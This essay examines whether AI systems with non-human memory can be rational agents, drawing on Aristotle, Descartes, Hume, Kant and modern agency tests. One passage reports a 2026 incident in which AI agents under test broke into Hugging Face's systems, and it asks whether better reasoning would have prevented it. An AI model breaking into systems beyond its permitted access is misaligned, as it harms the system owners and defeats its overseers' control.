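# Defining rational agency for artificial systems that do not remember as humans do

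## What the question asks, and what artificial systems have in place of memory

A rational agent is a system whose beliefs and choices can be judged by standards of reason. It can still be a rational agent if it falls short of those standards, as people often do. Philosophers use the idea to ask what someone ought to believe or do, and economists use it to predict how people and firms will choose. In artificial intelligence (AI), engineers aim to build rational agents, meaning programs that pick the actions most likely to achieve their goals.

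Most accounts of rational agency began as accounts of people, who learn, forget and recall things. A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, may start each conversation with no information from the previous one. In a different set-up, the same model may reread a complete record of its work before every step, or work from notes it wrote last week. No person's memory works in these ways. Whether the difference matters to rational agency depends partly on which of two questions we ask.

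### Being an agent, and being a good one

Something may lack what it takes to be a rational agent, or it may be a rational agent that performs poorly. Davidson (2004), in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, called irrationality "a failure within the house of reason" and distinguished it from the nonrational, which lies outside that house. A river is nonrational because it does not reason. Only a creature that reasons can be irrational, like a man who believes his business will recover because he badly wants it to.

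Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, distinguishes two sorts of norm in chess. Anyone who ignores the first sort, for example by sliding a knight along a diagonal, is not playing chess. The second sort, such as taking a checkmate when one is available, still applies to people who miss it, but they are playing badly. Philosophers call a requirement constitutive when it belongs to what a thing is, and Hanson uses the word for both sorts of norm. From here on, this report uses it only for the first, stricter sort, meaning something a system must have to be a rational agent at all. If memory is constitutive in this sense, a system that retains nothing is not an agent, but if memory is more like taking checkmates, the same system is an agent with a handicap.

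In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig defends what he describes as the majority view, that an agent needs quite a lot of reason. To credit a woman with the belief that there is a gun in the desk drawer, one has to credit her with many other beliefs, such as that guns fire bullets, that drawers open, and that the desk takes up space. If her beliefs and actions grew less coherent step by step, at some point it would stop being clear that she was an agent at all, although the word "agent" is too vague for an exact cut-off. Ludwig counts patterns across time as well as patterns at a single moment, which makes memory more relevant, because a system that carried nothing from one moment to the next would have trouble showing any pattern across time. He doesn't specify how long the pattern has to last, though, and one can appear within a twenty-minute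 conversation.

Rysiew (2008), in *Rationality Disputes*, is less persuaded by this line of thought. He reviews experiments in which people reason badly, including one about a fictional woman called Linda, described as a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Of the students without training in statistics, 89 per cent rated it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible. Graduate students in decision science did hardly better, at 85 per cent. Rysiew grants that we may have to see people as respecting some patterns of good inference before we can credit them with beliefs, but he sees no reason why they must respect most of them. Ludwig replies to such experiments that psychologists can identify a mistake like this one only if much of what the person believes and does is sensible. The two disagree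 about how much good reasoning a thinker needs, but both accept that people who fail these tests are thinkers. This is a useful check on claims about machines, because a standard that most of these graduate students failed is a poor standard for being an agent at all.

### Belief, action and the choice of goals

Rationality concerns both what to believe and what to do. In the traditional division, as Ludwig gives it, theoretical rationality aims at having true beliefs and avoiding false ones, and practical rationality aims at getting what one most wants, in the light of those beliefs. The two kinds differ in their aims rather than in whether a belief or an action is under assessment, since, as Rysiew shows, one can also assess a belief by whether holding it serves some further goal. For example, a patient's groundless confidence might help her through an operation. Losing information can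 damage either kind of rationality. An agent that has lost evidence may no longer know how confident to be, and an agent that has lost its plan may not know what to do next, even if it still knows a great deal.

Practical rationality further divides into pursuing goals efficiently and having goals worth pursuing. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* describes the first part, saying that we are instrumentally rational when we take necessary and effective means to our ends. Someone who decides to give up smoking, for example, should stop buying cigarettes. This rule is harder to accept when the ends are wicked or crazy, because it seems to imply that a murderer ought to buy the best available knife. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* sets out a popular response, which treats the rule as a requirement of consistency. The agent must either take the means or give up the end,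 and either satisfies the requirement.

Philosophers now call this sort of consistency structural rationality. They contrast it with substantive rationality, which is responding properly to the reasons one has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) uses the example of a person who intends to go to medical school, believes that this requires an entrance exam, and does not intend to take the exam. Her inconsistency is clear without knowing her grades or finances, but those details are needed to judge whether medical school is a sensible aim for her. Similarly, an examiner could find a structural fault in a system with an odd memory from a single snapshot of what it believes and intends. Judging its substantive rationality requires knowing what evidence it has available, which depends on what it has kept or can look up. Missing a fact is not always irrational.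 The same entry discusses a case from the philosopher John Broome in which Lois eats fish that contains salmonella but is not irrational, because she had no way of knowing about the contamination.

AI researchers have mostly taken goals as given. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) reports four notions of rationality that the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared, running from perfect rationality, the capacity to produce the most successful behaviour given one's information, to bounded optimality, which allows for limits on computing power. All four rest on maximising expected utility, which means choosing the action with the best probability-weighted average result on some measure of performance. The paper objects that this separates rationality from reasons, and from most of what people ordinarily mean by the word. The objection has some force, but the paper's remedy, which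 is to call such maximisers "ethical" instead of "rational", is hard to accept when the measure of performance could be anything. It seems better to assess separately how well a system pursues a goal and whether it can question that goal, and to identify which of these each definition covers, because a system might be very good at the first and incapable of the second.

### What people keep, and what language models keep

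Psychologists divide human memory into several kinds. Working memory holds the few things a person currently has in mind, such as a phone number they are about to dial. Episodic memory is memory of particular past events as things one experienced, such as failing a driving test. Semantic memory holds general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is in France, without any recollection of learning it. Procedural memory holds skills, such as riding a bicycle.

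Human memory loses and alters information, unlike a recording. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus tested himself on lists of meaningless syllables and found that within hours he had forgotten much of what he had learned, and that he forgot the rest more slowly. Half a century later, Frederic Bartlett had English readers retell an unfamiliar Native American story. They dropped the strange parts and altered others until the story was more like the ones they knew. Such work led to the view that remembering is partly reconstruction, in which a person builds a plausible past from fragments and general knowledge, usually without noticing.

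A language model has three places to keep information from the past. The first is its weights, the numbers inside the model that are set by training. They hold something like general knowledge and skill, and they usually stay fixed while the model is in use. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes them as parameters that "cannot be rapidly updated". The second is the context window, the text the model can take into account when it produces its next output. It serves as working memory, though in many current models it has room for several books. The third is external memory, which consists of notes, files or databases outside the model that it can write to and read from later.

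Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, make their main distinction between memory inside the model and memory outside it. Memory inside the model includes the weights and shorter-lived items such as the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. Their running example is an assistant that plans a two-day trip to Tokyo on a budget of $1,500. It looks up the user's preferences and drafts an itinerary. The user likes the draft but wants fewer train changes, and the assistant records a preference for trains with few transfers and the fact that the user accepted the plan.

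Hu and colleagues give the general form of such a system. At step *t* the agent chooses its action by the rule

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q)

where oₜ is what it observes, Q is the task, and mₜ is whatever it has just retrieved from its memory store Mₜ. The symbol π stands for the policy, the rule that takes the agent from its situation to an action. Three operations manage the store. Formation picks out of the latest events what might be useful later. Evolution merges the new entries with the old ones, settles conflicts and throws some material away. Retrieval fetches the entries that bear on the present step.

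Suppose the user now closes the conversation. The conversation has not changed the weights. The text in the context window is lost, and normally the cached results are too. The two notes survive, but they can affect a later conversation only if retrieval brings them back into the context window. Hu and colleagues allow for designs that retrieve only once, at the start of a task. When retrieval is off, the agent acts as if its store were empty. Information from the past can therefore be lost at three points: the agent may never write the note, may later discard it, or may fail to retrieve it.

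The maker of a commercial assistant, and sometimes the user, decides how much it keeps. Both surveys cover research designs, so they are a weak guide to any one product, but they show where the research effort is going. Huang and colleagues collected 218 papers on agent memory from 2023 to 2025, with a sharp acceleration in 2025, and they list retention across sessions among such agents' requirements. A bare language model does forget everything when a session ends, as people often say, but a system like the Tokyo assistant keeps some information.

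Huang and colleagues use "episodic memory" to mean an agent's stored records of what happened, where, when and with what outcome. This is a reasonable engineering use, but it leaves out having experienced the event, so even a diary would meet the definition. In this report, "episodic memory" keeps its psychological sense, which includes that experience, and "retention" means any trace of the past that can affect a later choice, whether or not it resembles human memory.

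### Three readings of "without human memory"

A system without human memory might keep nothing between episodes, where an episode is one conversation or one task. It might instead keep everything. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, the simplest formation rule adds each new observation to the store, and if an agent rereads the whole store at every step, nothing decays or has to be reconstructed. Or the system might keep information in a different form, such as notes and summaries it wrote earlier. These do not fade, but they can be wrong or incomplete from the start, and in a later session the system has no recollection to check them against.

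Whether a system fits a particular reading can depend on whether one looks within an episode or between episodes. An ordinary chatbot with no external memory has access to every word of the current conversation, at least until the context window fills up. Between conversations, it keeps the effects of training in its weights but no trace of what was said.

Arguments about memory and reason go wrong when they switch between these readings. A proof that an agent needs some trace of its past would count against the system that keeps nothing, but not against the others. The claim that forgetting is part of reason, if it is right, counts against the system that keeps everything. The claim that an agent must recollect its past, not just look it up, would count against the note-taking system as well, however good its notes are.

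### Five tests for a definition

There is no agreed list of conditions that a definition of rational agency must meet. The five below are working criteria, each justified only by the reason given with it.

A definition of rational agency should cover systems whose retention is unlike ours. If it requires human recollection from the outset, its wording alone settles whether machines qualify. There may be a good argument for that requirement, but it has to be made. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, shows that a neutral starting point is possible. It defines memory as the ability to store and retrieve information over time, and focuses on what a system can do, whatever the mechanism.

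A definition of rational agency should also not count every thermostat or lookup table (a fixed list that pairs each input with an output) as rational, unless it gives a reason for doing so. A definition that applies to everything can't help us decide whether chatbots are rational agents. Some economists infer preferences from behaviour alone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on practical reason notes that virtually any choice can then pass as an attempt to maximise utility. By that standard, a thermostat set to 20 degrees prefers that temperature and acts accordingly.

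A definition must also leave room for error. The same entry, drawing on the philosopher Douglas Lavin, observes that an "ought" nobody could violate is not really an "ought". In its example of ordinary failure, a person judges that she should go back to work on her paper but reads her mystery novel for another hour. She is still a rational agent. This test limits how a definition can satisfy the previous one, because requiring flawless reasoning would exclude people as well as thermostats.

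The definition has to come with a clear statement of which system is being judged, because otherwise the verdict can't be checked. A set of weights alone may deserve a different verdict from the same weights with a file of notes. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, partly because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may not be separable. They acknowledge that a model then looks more intelligent when someone builds better tools around it. It is hard to decide where the boundary of the agent should lie.

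Finally, a definition should give some answer about what an agent ought to think and do after losing information, since these systems lose it routinely. The example of Lois and her fish does not settle this, because Lois never had the information. An agent might open a project and find a note in its own files, "all tests passed", with no record of the tests. It may have good reason to trust the note, or it may need to run the tests again. It also has to decide whether yesterday's plan still binds it. Hanson describes a chess player who ought to move her queen, but leaves to take a phone call and never returns. She has broken no duty of chess, since the duty to make that move held only while she was in the game. A definition of rational agency ought to help decide whether a new session is continuing the old session's activity or, like the chess player, has left it and is no longer bound by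 its plan.

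## Memory in the classical accounts of reason: Aristotle, Descartes, Hume and Kant

### Aristotle: from many memories to one rule

Aristotle thought that people arrive at knowledge in stages, one of which is memory. His account in the *Posterior Analytics*, from the fourth century BC, starts with perception, which every animal has. An animal that keeps no impression of what it perceives knows only what it is perceiving at the time. In animals that do keep impressions, perception gives rise to memory, and many memories of the same thing form a single experience. Experience gives rise to the universal, the one thing that all the separate cases have in common. Aristotle traces both the craftsman's skill and the scientist's knowledge to this universal.

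The same steps appear at the start of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, where he adds a medical example. Someone who has noticed that a treatment helped Callias, Socrates and several others with the same illness has experience. He has an art once he grasps what these cases share and so judges that the treatment helps all patients of a certain constitution who have that illness. For Aristotle, reason includes this grasp of universals, the proofs built on them, and deliberation about what to do.

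Aristotle treats memory as necessary for reason but not as part of the intellect. In *On Memory and Reminiscence* (in the 1930 translation) he assigns it to perception, on the evidence that many of the lower animals have it. He says a person remembers something only if they are aware of having seen, heard or thought it before. He compares the trace in the mind to a painting of a man called Coriscus, which one can look at simply as a picture or as a likeness of Coriscus. Remembering means taking the trace as a likeness of something past. Aristotle mentions a deranged man named Antipheron who did this wrongly, taking things he had imagined for things that had happened to him. A chatbot makes a similar mistake when it invents an account of last week's conversation.

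A trained language model has something like Aristotle's universals without this sort of memory. Its weights hold general patterns from a great many cases, but normally no record of when it encountered any of them. An essay in e-flux (2026) on early theories of neural networks explains that a network can behave as if it remembers because earlier states affect later ones, without having to "represent its past as past". Since Aristotle needs memory mainly for reaching universals, the lack may do little harm to a system that already has them. It does more harm to learning, because a model with fixed weights can keep applying what it learned in training but can't turn new cases into a general rule unless they are stored somewhere until there are enough of them.

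They could survive in a file of notes, though Aristotle would not call reading the notes remembering. He distinguishes recollecting from relearning. A person who recollects gets from a starting point to what he is looking for on his own, for example from milk to white to mist, and so on to autumn. A person who can get there only with outside help has forgotten. By this test, an agent that reads its notes is relearning, at least if we count the notes as outside the agent.

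Aristotle connects recollection with reason. He says that many animals remember but that, as far as he knows, only human beings recollect, because recollection is "as it were a mode of inference". A person who recollects infers that they saw or heard something before and searches for it, which only an animal that can deliberate is able to do. This makes deliberation a condition of recollection, but Aristotle does not say here that deliberation requires recollection. On this account, a machine that cannot recollect because it has no past to search could still weigh the options in front of it.

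### Whether experience can be second-hand

It is harder to say whether a language model has experience in Aristotle's sense. His account starts from an animal's own perceptions, whereas a model starts mostly from text that people wrote about theirs. One reply is that the text supplies experience second-hand. A library of case histories describes thousands of patients like Callias, and a system that works out what the successful treatments had in common has taken the same step as Aristotle's doctor, using far more cases than any doctor sees in a lifetime.

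Other writers accept that the models draw on human experience but deny that this makes them reasoners. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares them with writing, print and internet search, as ways for people to use information that others have accumulated, and rejects the view that they are intelligent agents. The philosopher Shannon Vallor goes further in a New Humanist interview, *How AI prevents progress* (2024). She calls the models mirrors, which reflect patterns in human writing and do not reason at all, even when their answers are right. Her evidence included a simplified version of an old puzzle, in which someone has to take a goat across a river by boat. Models of the time suggested many pointless crossings, apparently because the original puzzle, which also has a wolf and a cabbage, requires several trips.

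That was evidence about the models of 2024. Better answers would not refute Vallor, since she thinks mirroring can also produce right answers, but this makes her claim hard to test. As a system succeeds more often on problems unlike those in its training text, calling its answers a reflection explains less.

Aristotle's own *Nicomachean Ethics* contains a better objection. Practical wisdom is the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation. Aristotle says young people can be excellent at geometry but lack practical wisdom, because it depends on familiarity with particular cases, which takes time to acquire. He doesn't think books can replace this experience. Medical handbooks describe treatments and even list which types of patient they suit, but he thinks they are useful only to experienced people, presumably because a beginner can't tell which type of patient he is looking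 at. He does see some value in second-hand experience. He advises us to listen to what older and experienced people say even when they can't prove it, because experience has given them an eye for things, but we don't acquire that ability by listening to them.

A model that has only ever processed text is much like the beginner with the handbook. But developers now also have models attempt tasks, such as writing a program, and adjust their weights according to whether the attempt worked. Such a model has had successes and failures of its own, although it keeps only their effects. An agent that runs a program and sees it fail also gets first-hand evidence, which it loses at the end of the session unless something stores it. Aristotle's objection therefore counts against a system that has only the handbooks, or one that cannot retain what its own actions led to, but it doesn't exclude machines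 in principle.

### Descartes: doing without memory

René Descartes wanted to depend on memory as little as possible. In his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, left unfinished around 1628, he describes two operations that lead to knowledge. Intuition is an attentive mind's grasp of something so clear that it leaves no room for doubt. Deduction is inferring what follows from things one knows for certain, often through many steps. By the end of a long deduction, the reasoner no longer sees the early steps and only remembers that they were sound. Descartes thought memory was too weak to rely on for this.

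In Rule VII, Descartes offers a way to rely less on memory in long deductions. Suppose someone has worked out how A relates to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E. He still doesn't see how A relates to E unless he remembers all four relations. Descartes advises him to run through them several times in one continuous movement of thought, until he passes from the first to the last so quickly that he uses almost no memory and seems to see the whole at once. In Rule XI, Descartes returns to the exercise and claims that it makes knowledge more certain and the mind more capable. He wants the reasoner to have everything in view so that there is nothing to remember, which is different from recommending forgetting, as Nietzsche later would.

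A language model working through a proof comes close to this. As long as the proof fits in the context window, the model can draw on the exact wording of every earlier line, however far back, each time it produces the next symbol. In one respect it is better placed than Descartes's reasoner, who has to rehearse the steps until he seems to see them together, because the model can draw on all of them in parallel.

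But having a line available is different from seeing that it follows. A tired student can have a whole proof on one page and still miss a mistake in the middle. Descartes asks for a clear grasp of each step and of how the steps connect, and rereading supplies only the material for that. An examiner could test for this grasp by planting a false step at line 7 and checking whether the system still builds on it at line 40. If it does, it falls well short of the ideal despite its perfect record of the proof. A system that catches the mistake has done what Descartes wanted the exercise to achieve, though he would probably not have called it intuition, by which he meant the clear perception of a conscious mind.

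Descartes accepted external aids. Rule XVI recommends writing down, in short symbols, whatever does not need immediate attention, to free the mind for what does. Aristotle's distinction between recollecting and relearning would not have troubled him much, since he cared about certainty and not about where the reasoner kept the steps.

Sometimes, though, an agent retains a conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. In the fifth of his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes observes that he cannot help believing that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles while he attends to the proof, but could come to doubt it once he turns his attention elsewhere. He answers that God exists and does not deceive, so he may go on trusting what he remembers having clearly perceived. An agent that finds only the note "all tests passed" has the same problem but can't use Descartes's solution. It needs ordinary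 reasons to trust the note, such as how often its notes have been right before and who else can write to the file.

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes also claimed that no machine could reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, or act well in all the circumstances of life. He argued that reason is a universal instrument, while a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each thing it does. He did not ask how much the machine could remember. Chatbots now give sensible replies on almost any subject, so a modern follower of Descartes has to either credit them with some reason or find a different test.

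### Hume: memory as habit

David Hume gave memory a larger part in reasoning about the world. He argues in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that someone new to fire could not tell that a flame is hot, however closely they examined it. We expect heat from a flame because we remember that heat accompanied the flames we saw before. This is how we come to call one thing a cause and another its effect. A creature that retained nothing might still compare two ideas it had in mind at once, but it could not infer a cause or an effect, so it would have no grounds for any belief about what it wasn't perceiving.

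But Hume thought we can reason from past cases without calling them up. A traveller who comes to a river stops at the bank without thinking back to things he has seen sink or people he has heard of drowning. Custom, meaning habit, has joined the idea of sinking to the idea of water so firmly that when he sees the water he expects to sink, before he has time to reflect. So causal reasoning needs retention but not episodic memory. Hume was therefore willing to say that animals reason, and he described our own reason as a kind of instinct.

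Language models fit Hume's account more easily than Aristotle's or Descartes's. Much of their training consists of predicting the next piece of a text and adjusting the weights when the prediction is poor. Through this process, repeated conjunctions form a large body of expectations without any recall of the instances.

A follower of Hume could still object that these are conjunctions of words. Hume knew that people learn a great deal from words. He says we believe that Julius Caesar died in the senate house because historians agree about it, and they relied on earlier reports that go back to witnesses. But he also says, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), that we trust testimony because we have usually found that it matches the facts. A system that has learned only from text has never compared a report with the event it describes, and can find out only which reports agree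 with one another. An agent that can run a program or read a sensor can make that comparison, but it would need to retain the results to form a habit of trusting some sources and doubting others.

### Kant: holding a thought together

Immanuel Kant asked what a mind must do to experience an object at all. Part of his answer, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, A100–102), is that the mind must bring back what it was aware of a moment ago. He calls this the synthesis of reproduction. One of his examples is drawing a line in thought. We have to think of its parts one after another, and if we lost the earlier parts each time we moved on to the next, we would never form the thought of a whole line. The same is true of thinking of the time from one noon to the next, or of counting up to a number.

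Kant adds, at A103, that besides bringing the parts back, we must be aware that what we are thinking now is the same as what we thought a moment before. Someone counting, for example, cannot reach a total unless she recognises the units in her mind as ones she has added one by one.

Retention is more basic for Kant than for Hume. On Hume's account, a mind that retains nothing cannot predict anything. On Kant's, it cannot even have a thought with parts, such as an argument or a plan. If Kant is right, some retention is constitutive of rational agency, and a system without any would not count as a reasoner, however sensible its outputs looked.

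The retention has to last only as long as the thought does. In the example of the line, the thinker need not know what she did yesterday or have a life story. John Locke had tied personal identity to consciousness of one's past, but Kant's argument about the line requires much less. Kant also doubted that a unified consciousness requires one lasting thing to carry it. Later in the *Critique* he imagines a row of elastic balls, in which each ball strikes the next and passes on its whole motion. In the same way, one substance might pass on its states, together with the consciousness of them, to a second, and the second to a third. The last would be conscious of all the earlier states as its own, without having been the same thing throughout. Kant is arguing against inferring a permanent soul from a unified consciousness, but the example is also relevant to a machine whose work passes from one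 processor to another. The change of hardware would be no reason to deny that the machine had completed a thought.

Engelsberg Ideas' *What Kant and Spinoza can teach us about AI* includes the claim that language models already perform a "computational analogue" of the unifying activity Kant described. The claim concerns attention, the operation by which a model weighs the words in its context window against one another. In the sentence "The bank was closed because the river flooded", attention is supposed to settle that the bank is the side of a river. (A high-street bank seems at least as likely to close in a flood, but the general idea is clear enough.)

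The comparison with reproduction is fair, because earlier words stay available and affect what the model does with later ones. When they drop out of the context window, the model has the problem Kant describes, since it cannot count the names in a list if the first half has gone and nothing has recorded a running total. Recognition is a harder case, because attention ensures only that an earlier item influences a later step, whereas Kant requires the thinker to grasp that it is the same item and to be able to think of the whole series as her own thought. A system could combine information from different places very effectively without doing that, so attention alone does not show that a model meets Kant's full requirement. Still, his argument counts only against a system that keeps nothing even while it is working something out, so it gives no reason to disqualify a chatbot merely because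 it forgets everything when the conversation ends.

### Whether reason judges ends

Hume and Kant also disagreed about the role of reason in deciding how to act. "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," Hume wrote in the *Treatise*. By passions he meant desires and emotions. He argued that a passion such as anger does not represent the world, so it can't be true or false, and reason can't contradict it. By reasoning, we can discover that the thing we want does not exist, or that our chosen means won't get it, and then the desire usually goes away. Hume thought a passion could be unreasonable only if it rested on one of these mistakes, so it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

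Kant thought reason could judge the end itself. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a man who needs money and considers borrowing it with a promise to repay, knowing that he never will. Kant has him ask what would happen if everyone in need did the same. Nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could get a loan by making one. The man cannot consistently will that everyone follow his rule, and Kant concludes that he must not make the promise, however much he wants the money.

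In 2026 the philosopher Sasha Mudd applied this dispute to AI in an essay for the magazine Aeon. The essay opens with a computer scientist telling an audience that language models optimise, that they get better at it from past experience, and that this is intelligence. Mudd sees Hume's view in this and sides with Kant. In the passages that Science and Culture Today quotes approvingly, she describes reason as including the power to ask "whether an end is worthy of us in the first place", and whether pursuing it treats other people as persons or as tools. She says that prior states push a merely mechanical being forward, whereas a rational being can act for the sake of a future it has imagined, such as a repaired friendship or a reformed law. She also points to a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

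Mudd worries about people as well as machines. In *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, a short commentary with the same title as her essay, Downes (2026) quotes her fear that people who get used to machines predicting and serving their wishes will lose confidence in asking which ends deserve their allegiance. In an earlier column for *Prospect* magazine, Mudd warned that AI tempts us into a "merely instrumental view of intelligence".

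People do hold the view she attacks. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, by Notes from the Circus, points out that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, takes intelligence to be roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. This view differs slightly from Hume's. Hume says that someone who prefers what they admit is a lesser good to a greater one makes no mistake of reasoning, whereas for an optimiser that is the basic mistake. Both views hold that reason does not choose our final ends, but they differ over whether it requires us to achieve them as fully as possible.

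Mudd's contrast between mechanical and rational beings cannot rest on the fact that prior states determine what a machine does. Kant himself held that human actions, considered as events in time, follow from earlier events like everything else in nature, and he saved freedom by arguing that we can also consider ourselves from another standpoint. Another essay in Aeon, which also starts from Kant, together with Hegel, agrees that freedom makes human beings unique but treats it as something with parts that we can analyse. If the analysis succeeded, someone might be able to build the parts. Imagining an unrealised future does not separate us from machines either, since a language model can draft a law that no country has ever had. The remaining difference is the power to judge whether that law, or any other end, is worth pursuing.

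The best Humean reply accepts that people judge their ends, but explains this judgment without attributing it to reason. Downes, who disagrees with Mudd's conclusion, notes that Mudd leaves out Hume's moral sense, our tendency to feel approval or disapproval when we consider someone's character or conduct. Hume also distinguishes violent passions from calm ones, such as kindness to children or a general wish for what is good. Calm passions cause so little disturbance that we mistake them for reason. Suppose a man wants revenge on a friend, but gives up the idea after thinking about what the friendship means to him. A Humean would say that one desire outweighed another once he saw both more clearly, even though it feels as if reason overruled desire. The same reply applies to Kant's borrower. Perhaps he can't will that everyone make false promises, but this will stop him from making one only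 if he cares about acting on rules that others could share.

Kantians can object to the Humean view with the example of someone whose desires do not conflict, such as a contented fanatic who feels no sympathy and has no second thoughts. If he has his facts right, a Humean can call him cruel and dangerous, but not unreasonable. A Kantian would say he has also failed to see a reason that applies to him whatever he wants. More facts about how people make decisions seem unlikely to settle this disagreement, because both sides can describe the same decisions in their own terms.

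For anyone building an agent, though, the two diagnoses imply different repairs. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face went wrong by failing to ask whether their goal justified the means, better reasoning might have stopped them. If Hume is right, better reasoning without different concerns would only have made them more effective at breaking in. It is safer to plan for Hume's diagnosis, since it does not assume that a system's goals will improve as its reasoning does.

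Neither Hume nor Kant makes the ability to judge ends depend on recalling one's past. Kant's borrower can test his rule in a single train of thought. A Humean agent needs settled concerns that can check its momentary ones, but Hume's account of habit allows the past to shape a mind that does not recall it. A language model's weights could hold settled concerns from one conversation to the next. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh may still be unable to judge ends, but showing this would require an argument that does not rest on its forgetting.

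## What separates an agent from a mere mechanism

A system that cannot judge its ends might still pursue them, or it might only react, as a mousetrap does when something touches the plate. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to tell pursuing from reacting, and these differ in how much they require a system to retain. An ordinary thermostat, a chess program, and a language model that runs tools make good test cases. Suppose the chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the resulting positions by a rule its programmers wrote. The language model has fixed weights and is repairing software by editing the code, running it, and reading the error messages.

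### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished agents from mere mechanisms by how we can best predict what they do. We can take the physical stance and calculate a system's behavior from the laws of physics and its physical make-up. With a machine, we can also take the design stance and assume it will do what its designer meant it to do. Or we can take the intentional stance, where we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. People who play against a chess program usually do this. They can't follow its millions of calculations, but they can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way.

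The computer scientist Allen Newell reached a similar view in 1982. Engineers can describe a computer by its circuits, or by the symbols its programs manipulate. Newell added a description above both, the knowledge level, which includes only the agent's goals, the actions open to it and what it knows. He connected these with one law, the principle of rationality, under which an agent will select an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. How the agent stores its knowledge doesn't matter at this level. One chess program may look up an endgame in a table while another works it out, but both know how to win it. Newell admitted that predictions based on this principle often fail. For example, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but no program can always work it out.

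Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that takes inputs to outputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best available action towards it. If the two kinds start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

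P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible agents, and M_d is the same average for the possible devices.

One test of agency compared how well two descriptions, agent and device, predicted the moves of a triangle on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wanted one of the balloons. Each possible device chose its next move based on the square in front of it and its previous move, a rule that allows over a hundred trillion different devices. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its moves about 940 times as probable as the device description did. The test also classed the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, so an agent can make mistakes and still be recognised. It classed a triangle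 that ran in circles or followed the walls as a device. Neither description fitted random moves well, but the test gave "device" a probability of 92 per cent.

In this experiment, the devices had more memory than the agents, because a device used its last move, whereas an agent needed only its present position and a goal. The observer has to keep a record, since the calculation uses the whole path. So a system can pass the test of interpretation without remembering anything between moves. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and one of their examples is the part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that picks a move from the current board without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well. By the same reasoning, the chess program and the language model are agents. The language model's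 next edit is easier to predict from the goal of getting the software to work than from its weights. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

One objection is that this test is too easy to pass, because we can interpret anything as having a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rock whose goal, which it always achieves, is to convince all observers that it is a rock. Dennett answered this kind of case with the example of the lectern he was speaking from. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this tells us nothing new about what it will do. An interpretation has to predict better than the mechanical description does. A falling stone fails this test because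 "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws do.

This reply deals with rocks and lecterns, but it is weaker against accidental success. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and objects that a test based only on what a system does could mistake the rock for something trying to stop the water. The rock may be too simple to fool anyone, since "it stays where it is" predicts its behaviour perfectly well. A harder case is a vast table of chess moves, filled in at random, that happens to win every game. "It wants to win" would be a far shorter description than the table itself. To find out whether the moves depend on what counts as winning, an observer would have to change the winning condition and see whether the moves change too.

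### Responding to consequences

Kenton and colleagues make this experiment the basis of their definition. An agent, they propose, is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so it goes where it meant to with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

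0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now the experimenter reduces the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse find this out. The two chances swap, and a mouse that goes for the cheese will start choosing left.

The experimenter also needs a control, because something else might have caused the change. Suppose the ice became so slippery that the mouse's choice had no effect on where it ended up. Moving the cheese should then not change its choice. If the mouse still responds, the consequences of its choice can't be the reason. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments correctly identify which parts of a system are decisions and which are goals, assuming, among other things, that agents always choose the best option.

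The thermostat fails the test for agency because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by having it try actions and strengthening those that earn a reward. They count the training process as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but generally not the finished policy, since it no longer adapts.

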